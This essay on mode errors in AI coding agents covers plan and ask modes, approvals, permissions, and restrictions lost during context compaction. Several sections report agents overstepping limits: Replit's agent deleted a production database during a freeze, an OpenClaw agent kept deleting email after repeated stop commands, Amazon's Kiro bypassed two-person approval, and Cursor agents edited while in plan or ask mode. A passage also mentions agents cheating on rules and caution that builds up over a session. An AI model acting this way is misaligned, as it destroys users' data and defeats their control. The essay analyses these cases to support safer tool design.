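Flight level change takes the aircraft to whatever altitude the crew has selected. In *Lasting Impact* (Rosenkrans, 2015), the investigator William Bramble explains that the pilot expected this mode to reduce thrust and had apparently forgotten setting the altitude to 3,000 feet less than a minute earlier. When the aircraft began to climb, he quickly pulled the thrust levers back, which stopped the climb but also put the autothrottle into hold mode.

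Boeing had meant hold mode as a convenience. Roger Cox writes in *Automation exceptions and flight path management* that pilots of older models had to disengage the autothrottle to adjust the thrust briefly. On the 777, the autothrottle detects that the pilot is moving the levers and stops controlling them. This is a simple way of inferring what the pilot wants, and the inference was correct that this pilot wanted to set the thrust himself. But he wanted to do so only for a moment, and believed that the autothrottle would resume controlling the speed once he let go.

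He also expected it to engage automatically if the aircraft became too slow. The 777 has such a feature, but it doesn't work in hold mode. The annunciator displayed HOLD inside a green box for ten seconds, and none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed. The pilot flying selected flight level change without calling it out, while the instructor was busy with the flaps.

Hold mode continues after the pilot lets go of the levers. With the autopilot already off, switching off both flight directors would have ended it. Asiana's pilots had an informal practice of switching both off on a visual approach and then turning one back on, but on this flight the instructor's stayed on. Switching that one off too would have restored the speed control that the crew didn't know they had lost. Cox counts 28 seconds from when the aircraft slowed below its approach speed of 137 knots until the instructor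 pushed the levers forward, too late to avoid the seawall.

Many other people misunderstood hold mode. A simulator instructor who had taught Asiana's pilots since 2006 learned only in 2012 that the mode disabled the low-speed protection. In 2010 a test pilot for the US Federal Aviation Administration, with 500 hours on the 777, was alarmed when a Boeing 787 with nearly the same logic did not maintain its speed. According to the board member Robert Sumwalt, Boeing then clarified the 787's manuals but not the 777's.

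The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) gives the crew's conduct as the probable cause, including the poorly managed descent, the unintended loss of automatic speed control and the late attempt to abandon the landing. Contributing factors included the complexity of the autopilot and autothrottle, which Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training had described inadequately and which "increased the likelihood of mode error". The board thought a simpler design and better training could reduce such errors. In its *Safety Recommendation* (2014), it asked the aviation regulator to require improved 777 training and to set up a special review of how the aircraft controls its speed.

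Boeing disagreed with the board's criticism that the design made errors more likely. Digital Journal quotes Boeing's reply that all the aircraft's systems "performed as designed". Cox agrees that they did, but a system can perform as designed and still make errors more likely. The mode was also only part of the problem. The approach was unstable at 500 feet, and the crew should have abandoned it then, whatever they believed about the autothrottle.

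A coding tool would have a similar flaw if saving a correction to a plan also approved the plan. The user would be thinking about the correction and might not realize they had approved the plan until the agent began editing.

### Three rules for changing an agent's mode

A designer can avoid such side effects by deciding in advance what may change the mode. Suppose an agent in plan mode has just described how it would reorganize a project, and the user replies, "OK, that works for me." What happens next depends on the rule:

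| Rule | What the agent does | Error to expect |
|---|---|---|
| The mode changes only on an explicit command | Stays in plan mode until the user operates a control | Withheld action |
| The agent proposes and the user confirms | Asks to start editing and waits for a click | Either, if the user clicks without reading |
| The agent infers the change from the conversation | Starts editing if it takes the remark as approval | Unrequested action |

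Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode*, the documentation for the coding agent CoCo Desktop, describes the propose-and-confirm rule. The agent starts in Agent mode, where it can make changes. It may propose switching to Plan mode if a task has several reasonable approaches or unclear requirements, and the user can accept or decline in a dialog. It does not propose this for typo fixes or for tasks with clear, specific instructions. When the plan is ready, the agent can propose switching back.

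A tool can also apply different rules to entering and leaving a restricted mode. An agent that switches itself from editing to planning can waste the user's time, but the switch can't damage a file. It therefore seems reasonable to let an agent restrict itself without asking, but to require the user's confirmation before it removes a restriction. Snowflake's agent asks in both directions. This is more cautious, but there is a reason for it, since a user who assigns a task and steps away won't want to return to a plan instead of finished work.

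### Why Codex ignores an order to start

OpenAI's *plan prompt*, a revision of the instructions for Plan Mode in its Codex agent, is the clearest example of the explicit-command rule. The text comes from a mirror of OpenAI's public code repository. Under this prompt, "user intent, tone, or imperative language" does not change the mode. Codex must treat a request to execute something as a request to plan the execution, so "Run the database migration" produces a plan for running the migration.

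The revision also removed an ambiguity. The previous wording, which OpenAI introduced in January 2026, kept Codex in Plan Mode until someone "explicitly instructed otherwise". A user could reasonably think that "Stop planning and start" was such an instruction. Under the revised wording, only a developer message, which the software supplies separately from what the user types, can end the mode. In the earlier Plan and Act example, this would prevent a casual remark from starting the editing. The user has to change the mode with a control, such as the keyboard shortcut Shift+Tab. According to OpenAI's *Slash commands in Codex CLI*, users cannot run the command for entering Plan Mode while a task is in progress.

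In Plan Mode, Codex may take actions that improve the plan without "mutating" the project, which mostly means without changing files that the version-control system tracks:

| Allowed while planning | Not allowed while planning |
|---|---|
| Reading and searching files | Editing or writing files |
| Analysing code without running it | Running formatters that rewrite files |
| Trial runs that leave tracked files alone | Applying patches or database migrations |
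| Tests and builds that write only to caches or build folders | Updating the saved results that tests compare against |

Allowing tests makes sense because it's hard to plan a repair without seeing what fails, but a test can have effects outside the project's files. A test suite that connects to a database shared with colleagues might empty the tables without changing any tracked file, and the wording of the first column appears to permit this. For doubtful cases, the prompt tells Codex not to do anything that would reasonably count as "doing the work" instead of "planning the work". This doesn't clearly exclude the test suite either, since the agent would be running it to plan.

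Snowflake's Plan mode is stricter. It excludes builds and installations and limits database queries to reads. Its agent is less likely to disturb a shared database but can't find out whether the project still builds. A disposable copy of the project and its database would let a planning agent run the tests without that risk, though setting one up takes effort.

The explicit-command rule annoys users when an agent responds to "Just do it" with another plan. Codex reduces the annoyance by showing the question "Implement this plan?" in the interface when a plan is finished. The prompt instructs the model not to ask "should I proceed?" itself, so the question comes from software that can also change the mode. According to a change note by OpenAI (2026), the interface had been treating any normal message at the end of the agent's turn as a plan, so it could show the question too early. In another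 change, OpenAI made the question appear only when a plan existed.

A designer can weigh the time an extra click takes against the time lost to wrong guesses, as with clarifying questions. Suppose operating the control takes five seconds and cleaning up after an unwanted start takes an hour. Letting the agent infer approval then saves time on average only if it is wrong less than once in 720 mode changes. If the cleanup takes a minute, the agent can be wrong almost once in 12. Inference is therefore fine for choosing between a short answer and a long one, but poor for deciding when to start changing a live system. An agent that has to refuse an order should at least name the control that would allow it, so that the user loses only five seconds.

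### Instructions compared with permissions

The Codex prompt is strict, but it is only text that a model reads. A model may follow "you must not edit files" almost every time and fail once, and only an enforced mode would stop that edit.

Users can't easily tell which kind of restriction they have. In *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?*, Armin Ronacher (2025) examined the plan mode of Anthropic's coding agent. The agent still had its file-writing tools and apparently used one to write the plan, although Ronacher had expected the mode to make the tools read-only. The only safeguard he found against other edits was a short prompt and repeated reminders not to make them. The agent could also enter plan mode by itself.

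That describes the program in December 2025. According to Anthropic's more recent documentation, some of the agent's tool calls in plan mode go to a permission check that the developer supplies, and others go to a classifier, a second model that reviews actions. Either can stop an action the first model has chosen, although the classifier can also make mistakes.

In OpenAI's Codex, one command enters Plan Mode and a separate one sets permissions, with presets that include "Read Only". OpenAI's *Best practices* also distinguishes the approval mode, which determines when Codex asks before running a command, from the sandbox mode, which determines what it can read and write. These separate settings give careful users more control, but a user who has chosen Plan Mode shouldn't assume that they have set the permissions too.

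Two reports on Cursor's forum show what can happen when a mode's restrictions fail. In *PLAN mode switches to AGENT mode without user input, causes extensive damage*, a user of a November 2025 version describes working on a plan with the agent. The user's messages included "looks great so far! thinking about this…", several questions, and a request for more features. While the user was away, the agent began to carry out the unfinished plan. It created around 50 files, and the user reported deleted files and lost data.

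The agent's own report on the incident traces the problem to a message in the format of a user's request, rather than to the more obvious "Looks great so far". The message told the agent to implement the plan and not to stop until every item was done, but the user had never written it. The report suggests that the planning tool had marked the plan as confirmed and that the planning system had then generated the message. This is again only a model's account of its own behaviour, but Cursor replied that it was "extremely helpful" and that the team already knew about execution without confirmation.

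If the account is right, the agent had little reason to doubt that the user wanted it to start. Better inference wouldn't have helped, because the evidence was false. A rule requiring an explicit command would also have failed if the harness had accepted its own message as the command. The harness needs to record where each instruction came from and change the mode only if it has a record of the user operating the control.

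The reminders the agent received were also inconsistent. They told it to go ahead if the user "wants you to begin executing the plan", but forbade edits until it was "explicitly instructed". If a user praised the plan without asking for anything, the agent could infer that the user wanted it to begin, even though it had received no explicit instruction.

The other report, *Cursor CLI in ask mode made changes*, concerns a version from March 2026. The user switched from agent mode to ask mode and told the agent to do something, such as add a copyright notice. The agent usually replied that this required agent mode, but this time it made the changes. The user was surprised but didn't mind the changes, which were small. Cursor called this a known issue with some models and suggested asking "How would you add a copyright notice?" instead of giving a direct instruction, because this "lowers the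 chance that the model decides to apply edits".

The workaround may well help, but people choose Ask mode so that they don't have to worry about how they phrase things. If a question is safer than a command in Ask mode, the user is still relying on how the agent interprets the sentence. In the earlier cases where an agent did not know it was in Ask mode, the attempted edits at least failed.

A restriction can apply at several levels, and each can fail differently:

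| Where the restriction is | What stops an edit | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | The model follows the instruction | The model ignores or misreads it |
| The harness | The software rejects the tool call | An unrestricted command line offers another route |
| The operating system or database | The agent's account has no right to write | Someone gives the account too many rights |

Snowflake documents its Plan mode as read-only for files, commands and database queries, which covers the most likely ways an agent could make changes. But users can't tell from such a description at which level the restriction is enforced. A tester can find out by ordering the agent to make a harmless change in plan mode. Having the harness attempt the change directly is a better test, because the result doesn't depend on whether the model refuses.

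### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a company founder's production database, the one a live product depends on. The founder had declared a freeze on code and actions and had repeatedly told the agent not to make any changes. The agent later wrote that it had deleted the database "without permission during an active code and action freeze". *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes the case in its analysis of 695 documented incidents.

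This looks different from the mode confusion in the other examples. An agent that rewrites a slow function when the user asks why it is slow has misunderstood what the user wants. Here the user had said several times what they wanted, so the simplest explanation is that the agent had the instruction and did not follow it.

A misunderstanding may still have contributed. The agent could have known about the freeze but misjudged what its commands would do, or treated them as an exception. Its later statement can't settle this, because it shows only that the agent could describe the freeze after the deletion.

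Two other incidents in the collection help to separate the possibilities:

| Agent | What the user had said | What the agent did | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Operator | Find cheap eggs nearby | Bought a dozen for about $31 | Misread a request for information |
| Replit's agent | Make no changes | Deleted the production database | Did not follow a known instruction |
| An OpenClaw agent | Stop, repeatedly | Continued deleting a Gmail inbox | Did not respond to an attempt to stop it |

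A clarifying question would have prevented the egg purchase, but it would not have helped the founder, who had already given the answer, or the owner of the inbox. Likewise, training a model to infer intentions better would address only the first of these three problems.

Permissions help in all three cases, even if nobody knows in advance which problem will occur. Whatever form Replit's freeze took, the agent could still run destructive commands on a live system. If the founder's declaration had also switched the agent to a read-only database account, the same commands would have returned an error. The founder could then have investigated the agent's reasoning with the data still in place.

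### What an approval covers

An agent usually needs approval to change things, and approvals are easy to interpret too broadly. *Coding agent fundamentals*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, lists as a common misunderstanding the idea that a good plan implies approval to implement it. It also separates approving a plan from approving the result.

Before the agent edits anything, the user reads the approach and the list of files it will affect, then decides whether this is the right change. After the edits, the user reads the altered lines and the evidence to decide whether the change worked. The first check fails if the user skims a plan because it sounds confident, and the second fails if the user accepts the result because they liked the plan. The slides recommend choosing, before any edits exist, what evidence will show that the change worked. For the slow function, that evidence might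 be that the page loads within a second and still shows the same records.

Agreeing with a plan is also different from telling the agent to begin. A developer may think the plan is right but want to wait until a colleague has finished with the same files. An interface can separate the two with one button to save the plan and another to start the work.

Once work begins, the agent is often allowed to do far more than the user has approved. Snowflake's plans typically contain three to eight steps. When the user clicks "Build", the tool returns to Agent mode and starts on the steps, but Agent mode allows every kind of file edit, shell command and database statement. Suppose the fourth step fails because a table has the wrong format. Agent mode lets the agent delete the table and create a new one, even though the plan the user approved included neither action.

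A harness could narrow this gap by recording the files and databases that the plan names, and asking the user again before the agent changes anything else. It could also require approval for certain kinds of action, as OpenAI does for every call to an outside app or tool that is labelled destructive, even if the tool is also labelled read-only. This protects the user only if whoever made the tool labelled it correctly.

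Consent to one action doesn't extend to the next. Codex has a command that approves a single retry of an action its automatic reviewer has denied, but its permission setting stays in force until the user changes it. A user who means to approve one action but changes the setting instead has approved an unknown number of future actions. Buttons that read "Allow this once" and "Allow until I change it" would make the difference hard to miss.

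Each approval should also apply to only one version of the plan. In the Cursor report, the user asked for control from a web interface after the agent had drafted its first plan. Even if the user had approved that draft, the approval would not have covered the addition. If a plan changes after approval, the harness should show the user the changes and ask them to approve those.

Permissions granted for another purpose are also a risk. Wang and colleagues describe an incident in which Amazon's Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated access. The agent bypassed the rule that two people must approve production changes and took a cloud service offline in mainland China for roughly 13 hours. The engineer may have needed that access for other work, but that didn't justify giving it to an agent fixing a bug.

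None of this requires the agent to ask before every action. A user can sensibly approve all edits to three named files at once, but the agent should ask separately before deleting data. In another of the incidents, a Cursor agent deleted a production database and its backups in about nine seconds, so notifying the user immediately would have helped little.

### Are plan modes worth the trouble?

Some experienced users think plan modes do more harm than good. In *Plan Mode Is A Trap*, Tim Kellogg describes giving the same programming interview to between 10 and 15 candidates, who could use any AI tools they liked. The more time they spent planning, the longer and more complex their implementations became, a correlation he calls "almost perfect". Kellogg suspects the user and the agent encourage each other to add sophisticated features that nobody needs.

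The sample is small and informal, and Kellogg admits to not knowing the cause. Candidates who like elaborate designs may simply plan for longer and build more. Kellogg concludes, more mildly than the title suggests, that the trouble is not inherent in plan mode and that users should explain their circumstances to the agent before discussing technology with it.

Ronacher objects that a separate mode complicates the interface when the user could just ask the model to plan, and prefers to work on a plan in an ordinary file that is easy to see and edit. Another danger is that someone who sees "Plan mode" on the screen may stop watching the agent, which is reasonable if the harness blocks edits but risky if a prompt only discourages them.

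Defenders reply that mistakes are easier to correct in a plan than in code. JetBrains, whose coding agent Junie has a plan mode, argues that adjusting a plan is much faster than reverting code that doesn't match the user's intent. Anthropic similarly argues in a course for engineers that without a written plan, reviewers first see the finished change, when rework is slow. Both companies sell the tools they recommend, and neither provides measurements to support its argument. But the reasoning is sound for a large change that could go in several directions.

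The case for planning first is much weaker for small tasks. *Planning Mode in Practice* (Vaughan, 2026) calls plan mode invaluable for ambiguous problems but "actively wasteful" for a single-file fix. Snowflake similarly recommends Agent mode for a bug with a clear error message, and planning first for moving a project to a new framework.

Much of the disagreement arises because plan modes combine a way of working with a restriction. The complaints about overhead concern the way of working, with its interviews and long documents. The danger of false assurance comes from a restriction that may not hold, and enforcing it with permissions removes most of that danger without requiring a longer plan. Tools can offer the restriction separately, as a properly enforced ask mode does. The programmer who wants to know why a function is slow could then get an explanation without risk to the file or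 an eight-step proposal for rewriting it.

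## Keeping an earlier mode from carrying over

A mode that suits the task at first can become wrong when the task changes. The user may keep working as if the old mode still applied, for example by giving orders to an agent that can only answer questions. The agent may also keep editing after the user has gone back to asking questions, or keep discussing after the user has asked for a change. A control that only the user can operate doesn't prevent carryover by the user, who may forget to use it.

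### Users who forget to switch

In *Why does "Ask" create code?*, a thread on Cursor's forum, one user says they often forget to switch from Ask mode back to Agent mode. When they then request a change, the agent uses time and tokens (the small pieces of text that AI companies charge for) on a solution that it doesn't apply. The user accepts the blame but thinks Cursor could make it clearer when Ask mode is on. Forgetting that Ask mode is on only means that the agent doesn't make the change, but if a user forgets that Agent mode is on, the agent may change a file in response to a casual remark.

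In a 1995 experiment, Robert Rogers and Stephen Monsell showed people pairs of characters such as "G7". People classified the letter as a vowel or a consonant for two pairs, then the digit as odd or even for the next two. They always knew which task was coming, yet they were slower and made more errors on the first pair after each change. More time to prepare reduced this "switch cost" but did not eliminate it. Alan Allport and colleagues had argued a year earlier that much of it comes from the previous task staying partly active in the mind.

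Leaving Ask mode on all afternoon is an ordinary failure of memory. A switch cost lasts a fraction of a second, so it can't explain the lapse, but the experiments show that an old task can interfere even when people know it is over.

Habits can carry over as well. In a capture slip, a familiar routine takes over from a similar one the person intended. In an example Norman collected, someone who had recently been playing cards was counting photocopied pages and went from ten to "jack, queen, king". A user who has spent the morning in plan mode might make a similar slip by typing "then delete the old table" into a session where the agent can act. This could happen even if the user saw the mode label a minute earlier.

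### A mode that the user has to hold

Interruptions make it easier to lose track of a mode. In *The Prevention of Mode Errors Through Sensory Feedback*, Sellen, Kurtenbach and Buxton (1992) interrupted people using a simplified version of vi, a text editor with one mode for typing text and another for moving around. Twelve expert vi users and twelve novices had to insert the string "errorerror" after each of 75 capitalized words. Every few seconds, another computer beeped until they clicked on a number, so they repeatedly had to return to the editor and work out which mode it was in.

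Each person tried four versions of the editor. In two, they switched modes with keys, and in the other two, they held down a foot pedal while inserting text. One key version and one pedal version also turned the screen dark pink in insert mode.

Both the pedal and the pink screen reduced mode errors, but the pedal helped more. The choice between pedal and keys accounted for 11% to 16% of the variation in errors, depending on how the researchers counted them, while screen colour accounted for 4% to 5%. The pedal also helped people resume editing sooner after an interruption, but the colour did not. Experts made slightly more errors than novices, though the difference could have been due to chance. Sellen and colleagues suggest that experts can tolerate more errors because they correct them so quickly.

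The pedal might have worked only because it left the hands free. To check this, the researchers gave 15 more experts a latching pedal, which started insert mode with one press and ended it with another. Experts made far fewer errors with the held pedal than with the latching one, which by the stricter count was no better than the keys. The held pedal helped because users had to keep the mode going themselves. However, they pressed or released it a fraction of a second too early or late 18 times, compared with twice for the latching pedal.

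Experts using the keys habitually pressed Escape just to make sure they had left insert mode, which did no harm if they already had. They couldn't do this with the latching pedal, because an extra press would have changed the mode. The toggle in the Plan and Act example has the same defect, which separate buttons would fix.

The held pedal is a quasimode in Raskin's sense. The Shift key is an everyday example because, unlike caps lock, it turns off when the typist lets go.

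### Permissions that end by themselves

A mode that lasts only while the user holds down a pedal ends without anyone having to remember to end it. Users wouldn't want to hold down a pedal for two hours while an agent works, but a conversational mode can also end automatically.

The Cursor user who kept forgetting Ask mode created a command, "/adviceonly", that adds an instruction to a single message to give advice and not update any code. The tool stays in Agent mode, so the user can request a change in the next message without switching modes. The user now rarely needs Ask mode.

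This works less cleanly than a Shift key. The instruction is only a prompt, so it doesn't block an edit. It also stays in the conversation, and the agent rereads it before answering later messages. The command therefore keeps the user from carrying over the earlier mode, but the agent may still be following the restriction when the user thinks it is over.

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* describes a feature that could keep an earlier mode from carrying over. Developers can add a system message that Anthropic's software leaves out of the model's input once a later user message follows it. Anthropic suggests using it for reminders, such as telling the model that the user can't see a command's output. A harness could also use it for an instruction like "answer this one without editing". But tool results can also arrive as user messages, so the harness would have to add a new copy of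 the instruction after each round of results until the agent finished its answer. The restriction would then expire when the user next wrote.

Limiting a mode to one message often ends it too soon. A user who says "Let's just talk this through" expects the agent to hold off on edits for several messages. Permission to edit can also end too early. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 sometimes stops to ask "Shall I apply this?" about a step that the original request already covered.

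Permission to edit should therefore usually end when the task the user requested is done. If a user allows edits to fix a login bug, the harness could withdraw the permission once the agent has reported the fix and the user has accepted it. Withdrawing it too soon makes the user click once more, but if it never ends, a question asked the next morning may lead to an edit.

### How earlier turns affect an agent's replies

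A language model normally generates each reply from the whole conversation so far. This lets the model resolve references such as "it" in "Rename it", but also allows an earlier task to affect a later one.

Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024) made the first attempt to study this systematically in *LLM Task Interference*. They showed a model several completed examples of one task, then a question from a different task, and compared its accuracy with its accuracy when given the question alone. After six news summaries, accuracy on algebra questions fell by 8% in relative terms for GPT-4 and by 23% for Mistral 7B, a much smaller model. The effect varied unpredictably between models and tasks. Six examples of judging whether film reviews were positive lowered GPT-4's algebra accuracy by 9% but raised Mistral's by 12%. When judging film reviews was the final task, only one of the 12 task switches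 changed accuracy by more than 3%.

If a model performs worse after a long conversation than with no conversation, the change of task may not be the cause, since any history might have had the same effect. To isolate the effect of changing tasks, Kawarada, Ishigaki and Takamura (2026), in *Multimodal Task Interference*, compared histories with equal numbers of examples, either from the same task as the final question or from another. They tested GPT-4.1 mini and three open models on tasks involving text and images. With three examples, GPT-4.1 mini scored 30% lower on image tasks after text tasks, but only 3% lower on text tasks after image tasks. Its average loss was 15% when the earlier task required a different form of answer and 9% when the form was the same. The comparison between answer forms may be more relevant to coding agents, because explaining and editing also produce different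 forms of output.

This comparison also has a weakness, because examples of the same task help the model. Suppose a model scores 60 with no history, 70 after examples of the same task and 58 after examples of another. Kawarada and colleagues' measure would show a loss of 17%, but most of that gap exists because same-task examples raised the score to 70. Gupta and colleagues' measure, which compares against the score with no history, would show a loss of 3%.

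Both studies show that an earlier task can interfere with a later one. But they score only whether the answer is good. A model that is still writing summaries when asked to do algebra, which would be mode carryover, gets the same low score as one that makes a mistake in the algebra.

Sinha, Steck and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Continuity*, looked more directly at whether models let go of old material. They joined unrelated conversations together and asked ten models, at each user message, whether the topic had changed and which earlier turns were still relevant. At a change of topic, the correct answer to the second question was none. The table gives the share of topic changes at which a model still listed at least one earlier turn:

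| Model | Factual questions | Personal chat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.2% | 4% |
| o3 | 0.3% | 31% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.6% | 11% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 95% |

GPT-4o mini was the best of the ten models at detecting topic changes in the personal chats, yet it kept old material every time. Noticing a change and acting on it are evidently separate abilities. A phrase announcing the new topic reduced how often o3 kept old material in the chats from 31% to 18%, so telling an agent that the discussion is over is worthwhile but may not be enough. Most models were also worse at detecting changes later in a conversation.

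These models are all well behind current ones, which may do much better. But a change of mode may be harder to notice than a change of topic. When a user spends eight messages discussing a function and then writes "Rename it", the topic stays the same and only the kind of task changes.

The best-known result on long conversations comes from *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, in which Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions for six kinds of task into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. The 15 models they tested performed 39% worse on average than when they received the whole instruction at once. Since the task never changed, this was a general decline over several turns, not mode carryover.

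According to Laban and colleagues, models guess at missing details early, propose a full solution too soon, and then rely on it too heavily. An agent that decides in its second reply that the user wants an edit could also rely too heavily on that decision.

Later work has mostly supported this picture. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the decline to misread intentions rather than a lack of ability. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) reports that a model's final answer usually stays close to its previous reply, and that this is equally true when the earlier conversation was poor. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) describes a maze experiment in which the quality of an agent's first four steps strongly affected its next 60. Showing the agent only its most recent steps did not solve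 the problem, presumably because those steps already repeated the early pattern.

Training may fix the decline in performance when information is spread over several messages. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, state that even frontier models show this decline, but they trained small models to reach 92% to 100% of their single-message performance. In their method, a model learns from how it responds when it gets all the information at once. The same method could perhaps teach an agent to respond to "Why is this slow?" after 20 edits as it would if the question came first. But that would sometimes be wrong, because 20 requests for fixes are evidence that the user wants another fix.

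None of these experiments measures whether an agent keeps editing after its user goes back to asking questions. Lim and Neo's audit of "how" and "why" questions came closest, but it had no comparison sessions without earlier edits. The unrequested changes they saw may have come partly from carryover and partly from a general tendency to act.

### Role-play and accumulated caution

Role-play seems particularly likely to persist, because people often leave it without saying so. A user who has been practising for a job interview may ask, "Is there a bug in line 40?" The agent could answer as itself or as the interviewer, who would want the candidate to find the bug. If models stay close to their previous reply, as *Breaking Contextual Inertia* suggests, there is a real risk that the agent will answer as the interviewer.

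There is little direct evidence on whether models stay in character after role-play ends. In Sinha and colleagues' study, o3 kept old material far more often in personal chats, where speakers had assigned personas, than in factual conversations. But the researchers tested whether the model could tell which earlier turns were relevant, not whether it would stay in character. A designer can avoid much of the uncertainty by giving role-play an explicit end, such as a "Leave role-play" button, and having the harness notify the model when the user presses it.

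An agent can also carry over too much restraint. Anthropic lists "caution that builds up" among the ways Claude Fable 5.2 differs from earlier models. The list doesn't elaborate, but the phrase suggests a model that becomes more hesitant as a session goes on. If so, one warning about a production database in the morning might lead the agent to ask needless questions about a test file in the afternoon, after the danger has passed.

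### When should "don't change anything" expire?

Suppose a user opens a conversation with "Let's just discuss this function, don't change anything". They talk about what it does and whether its name is misleading. In the ninth message the user writes "Rename it", and in the tenth, "The loop below it is ugly too." Whether the agent should change the file depends on how long the original restriction lasts:

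| The restriction lasts until | "Rename it" | "The loop below it is ugly too" | Main error risked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user revokes it | The agent explains the rename but leaves the file alone. | The agent suggests a better loop. | Withheld action |
| The task ends | The agent renames the function if it judges that the discussion is over. | The agent may rewrite the loop. | Either, if the agent misjudges where the task ends |
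| The user gives a contrary instruction | The agent renames the function. | It depends on how much of the restriction the rename cancelled. | Unrequested action |

**Until revoked** is the safest rule for the files but the most irritating for the user, who has just given a clear order. It works like the Cursor user's forgotten Ask mode, except that no label shows the mode is on. An agent that follows this rule should at least explain why it hasn't renamed anything and what the user can say to lift the restriction.

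The second rule matches what people usually mean, since they rarely intend "just discuss" to apply to everything they say afterward. But conversations rarely have clear endings. If the user writes "OK, thanks, that makes sense" in the eighth message, the agent may conclude that the discussion is over and treat the next complaint about the code as a request to fix it.

The third rule gives the best result for "Rename it" if the user meant it as an order. They could also have been thinking aloud, as in "Rename it, split it in two, and we'd nearly be there." Suppose the agent is 90% sure that the user wants the rename now, and compares this with the threshold from the earlier calculation. If one click can undo the change, the threshold is 85% and the agent should go ahead. If the user would have to find and reverse the rename by hand across many files, the threshold is 94% and the agent should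 ask.

Whether the restriction still applies after the rename is a harder question. The user has made one exception to "don't change anything" but hasn't lifted the rule, so the agent should rename the function, leave the loop alone, and say something like "Renamed. I'm still not changing anything else." The second sentence of that reply takes a second to read and makes it easy for the user to say that other edits are fine too.

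*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines such restrictions as remaining in effect until the user revises or revokes them, or their scope ends. This combines all three rules, which is sensible as a definition but leaves the agent to decide which of them applies. A reasonable default is to let restrictions last longer than permissions, because a leftover permission can result in the user losing a file, whereas a leftover restriction usually means they have to send another message.

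This default risks letting old restrictions pile up. A user who said "don't touch the tests" on Monday may have forgotten it by Thursday, when they ask the agent to get the build passing and the only fault is in a test. The agent should then mention the old restriction and ask whether it still applies.

### When a summary leaves the restriction out

All three rules assume that the agent can still read the first message. In a long session it may not be able to, because a model can only take in a limited amount of text at once. When a conversation approaches that limit, the harness usually has a model summarize it and continues from the summary alone, which developers call compaction. If the summary omits "don't change anything", the restriction lapses even though nobody decided to lift it.

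In the example, the agent would still rename the function correctly, as the user asked. But one message later, an agent with no memory of the restriction might well mistake the remark about the loop for a request to fix it.

Wang and colleagues tested this with an email inbox, after a much-discussed incident in which an OpenClaw agent that had been told to confirm before acting deleted emails anyway. They asked an agent running the open model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete, adding "don't act until I tell you to". After compaction, the agent received a message such as "continue", which did not authorize any deletions. They ran 100 sessions:

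| Stage | Sessions with an unapproved deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 |
| After compaction | 30 |
| After compaction, with the restriction restated | 13 |

The restriction survived in only 25 of the summaries. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%), so losing the restriction made a large difference. But restating it did not bring deletions back to zero. One reason may be that a summary can also change the task. In a session that Wang and colleagues reproduce, the user had asked only for suggestions, but the summary described the job as deleting promotional emails and spam, which changed what "Continue" meant.

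Their broader tests placed 15 restrictions and preferences in long conversations. Summaries and other methods of shortening the text kept only 17% of them on average. Retention was much higher in short conversations, reaching about 90% in the best case, and was generally better for restrictions near the end. Calling a restriction important also helped, but not enough to ensure it was kept. Doing so raised retention from 9% to 22% with one combination of model and summary prompt.

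Results from real coding sessions look better. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) extracted 269 user instructions from 44 of the sessions in Baumann and colleagues' collection and found that the next summary preserved 81% of them. Wang and colleagues mostly tested smaller models and usually put the restriction at the start of about 100,000 tokens of other material, which probably explains much of the gap.

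The instructions that went missing were mostly the ones that matter for modes:

| Kind of instruction | Missing from the next summary |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What not to do or touch | 36.8% |

Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary focuses on what it needs to continue the task, and that it can continue without a restriction, though not correctly. The agent can also recover many requirements from the half-finished code, but an untouched file doesn't show that the user wanted it left alone.

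Repeated summarizing makes this worse because each summary builds on the last. In another of Salle and colleagues' experiments, agents had to recreate a program under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted about one rule and the tenth omitted about two. Models differed greatly, with Claude Opus 4.6 omitting an average of 0.5 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.7. These figures don't show whether the omissions changed what the agents did. The agents that cheated had started before the first summary.

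Better instructions to the summarizing model help somewhat. Anthropic's guide to Fable 5.1 recommends telling it to preserve anything the user has ruled out, "stated exactly", and to stay closer to the user's words than to its own. But Salle and colleagues had already asked for constraints that should persist in their experiments' prompt, and the summaries still omitted them. Wang and colleagues also tried a prompt specifically for restrictions, but the summaries preserved fewer than 40% of them in ordinary chat.

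Keeping restrictions separate from the summary worked much better. Wang and colleagues had a small model copy any restrictions in each user message to a list and attach the list to every summary. The list captured 90% to 95% of the restrictions. When the main model had to choose between obeying a restriction and violating it, it obeyed 93% to 96% of the time, compared with about 54% when it had only the summary.

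Such a list needs a way to remove entries. Otherwise every summary would restore "don't change anything" in full, even if the user had lifted it hours earlier. Each entry could record the user's words, any exceptions and what would end the restriction. In the example, the entry would read "Don't change anything, except the rename requested in message 9; lasts until the user allows edits." The user should be able to see the list and delete entries, since they know best which restrictions are out of date.

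Even a perfect list is text that a model can disregard. Where an unwanted change would cause serious problems, the harness can offer to switch to read-only mode when the user first says "don't change anything". If the user accepts, the agent has no editing tools, even if a later summary omits the instruction.

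## Telling an exercise from real work

Read-only tools protect files from an agent that has misread a request, but they don't help when the task is to change something and it is unclear whether that thing is real. Suppose a developer asks an agent to delete every customer record so that the team can practise restoring them from a backup. This is a sensible drill on a copy of the database but would be disastrous on the live one.

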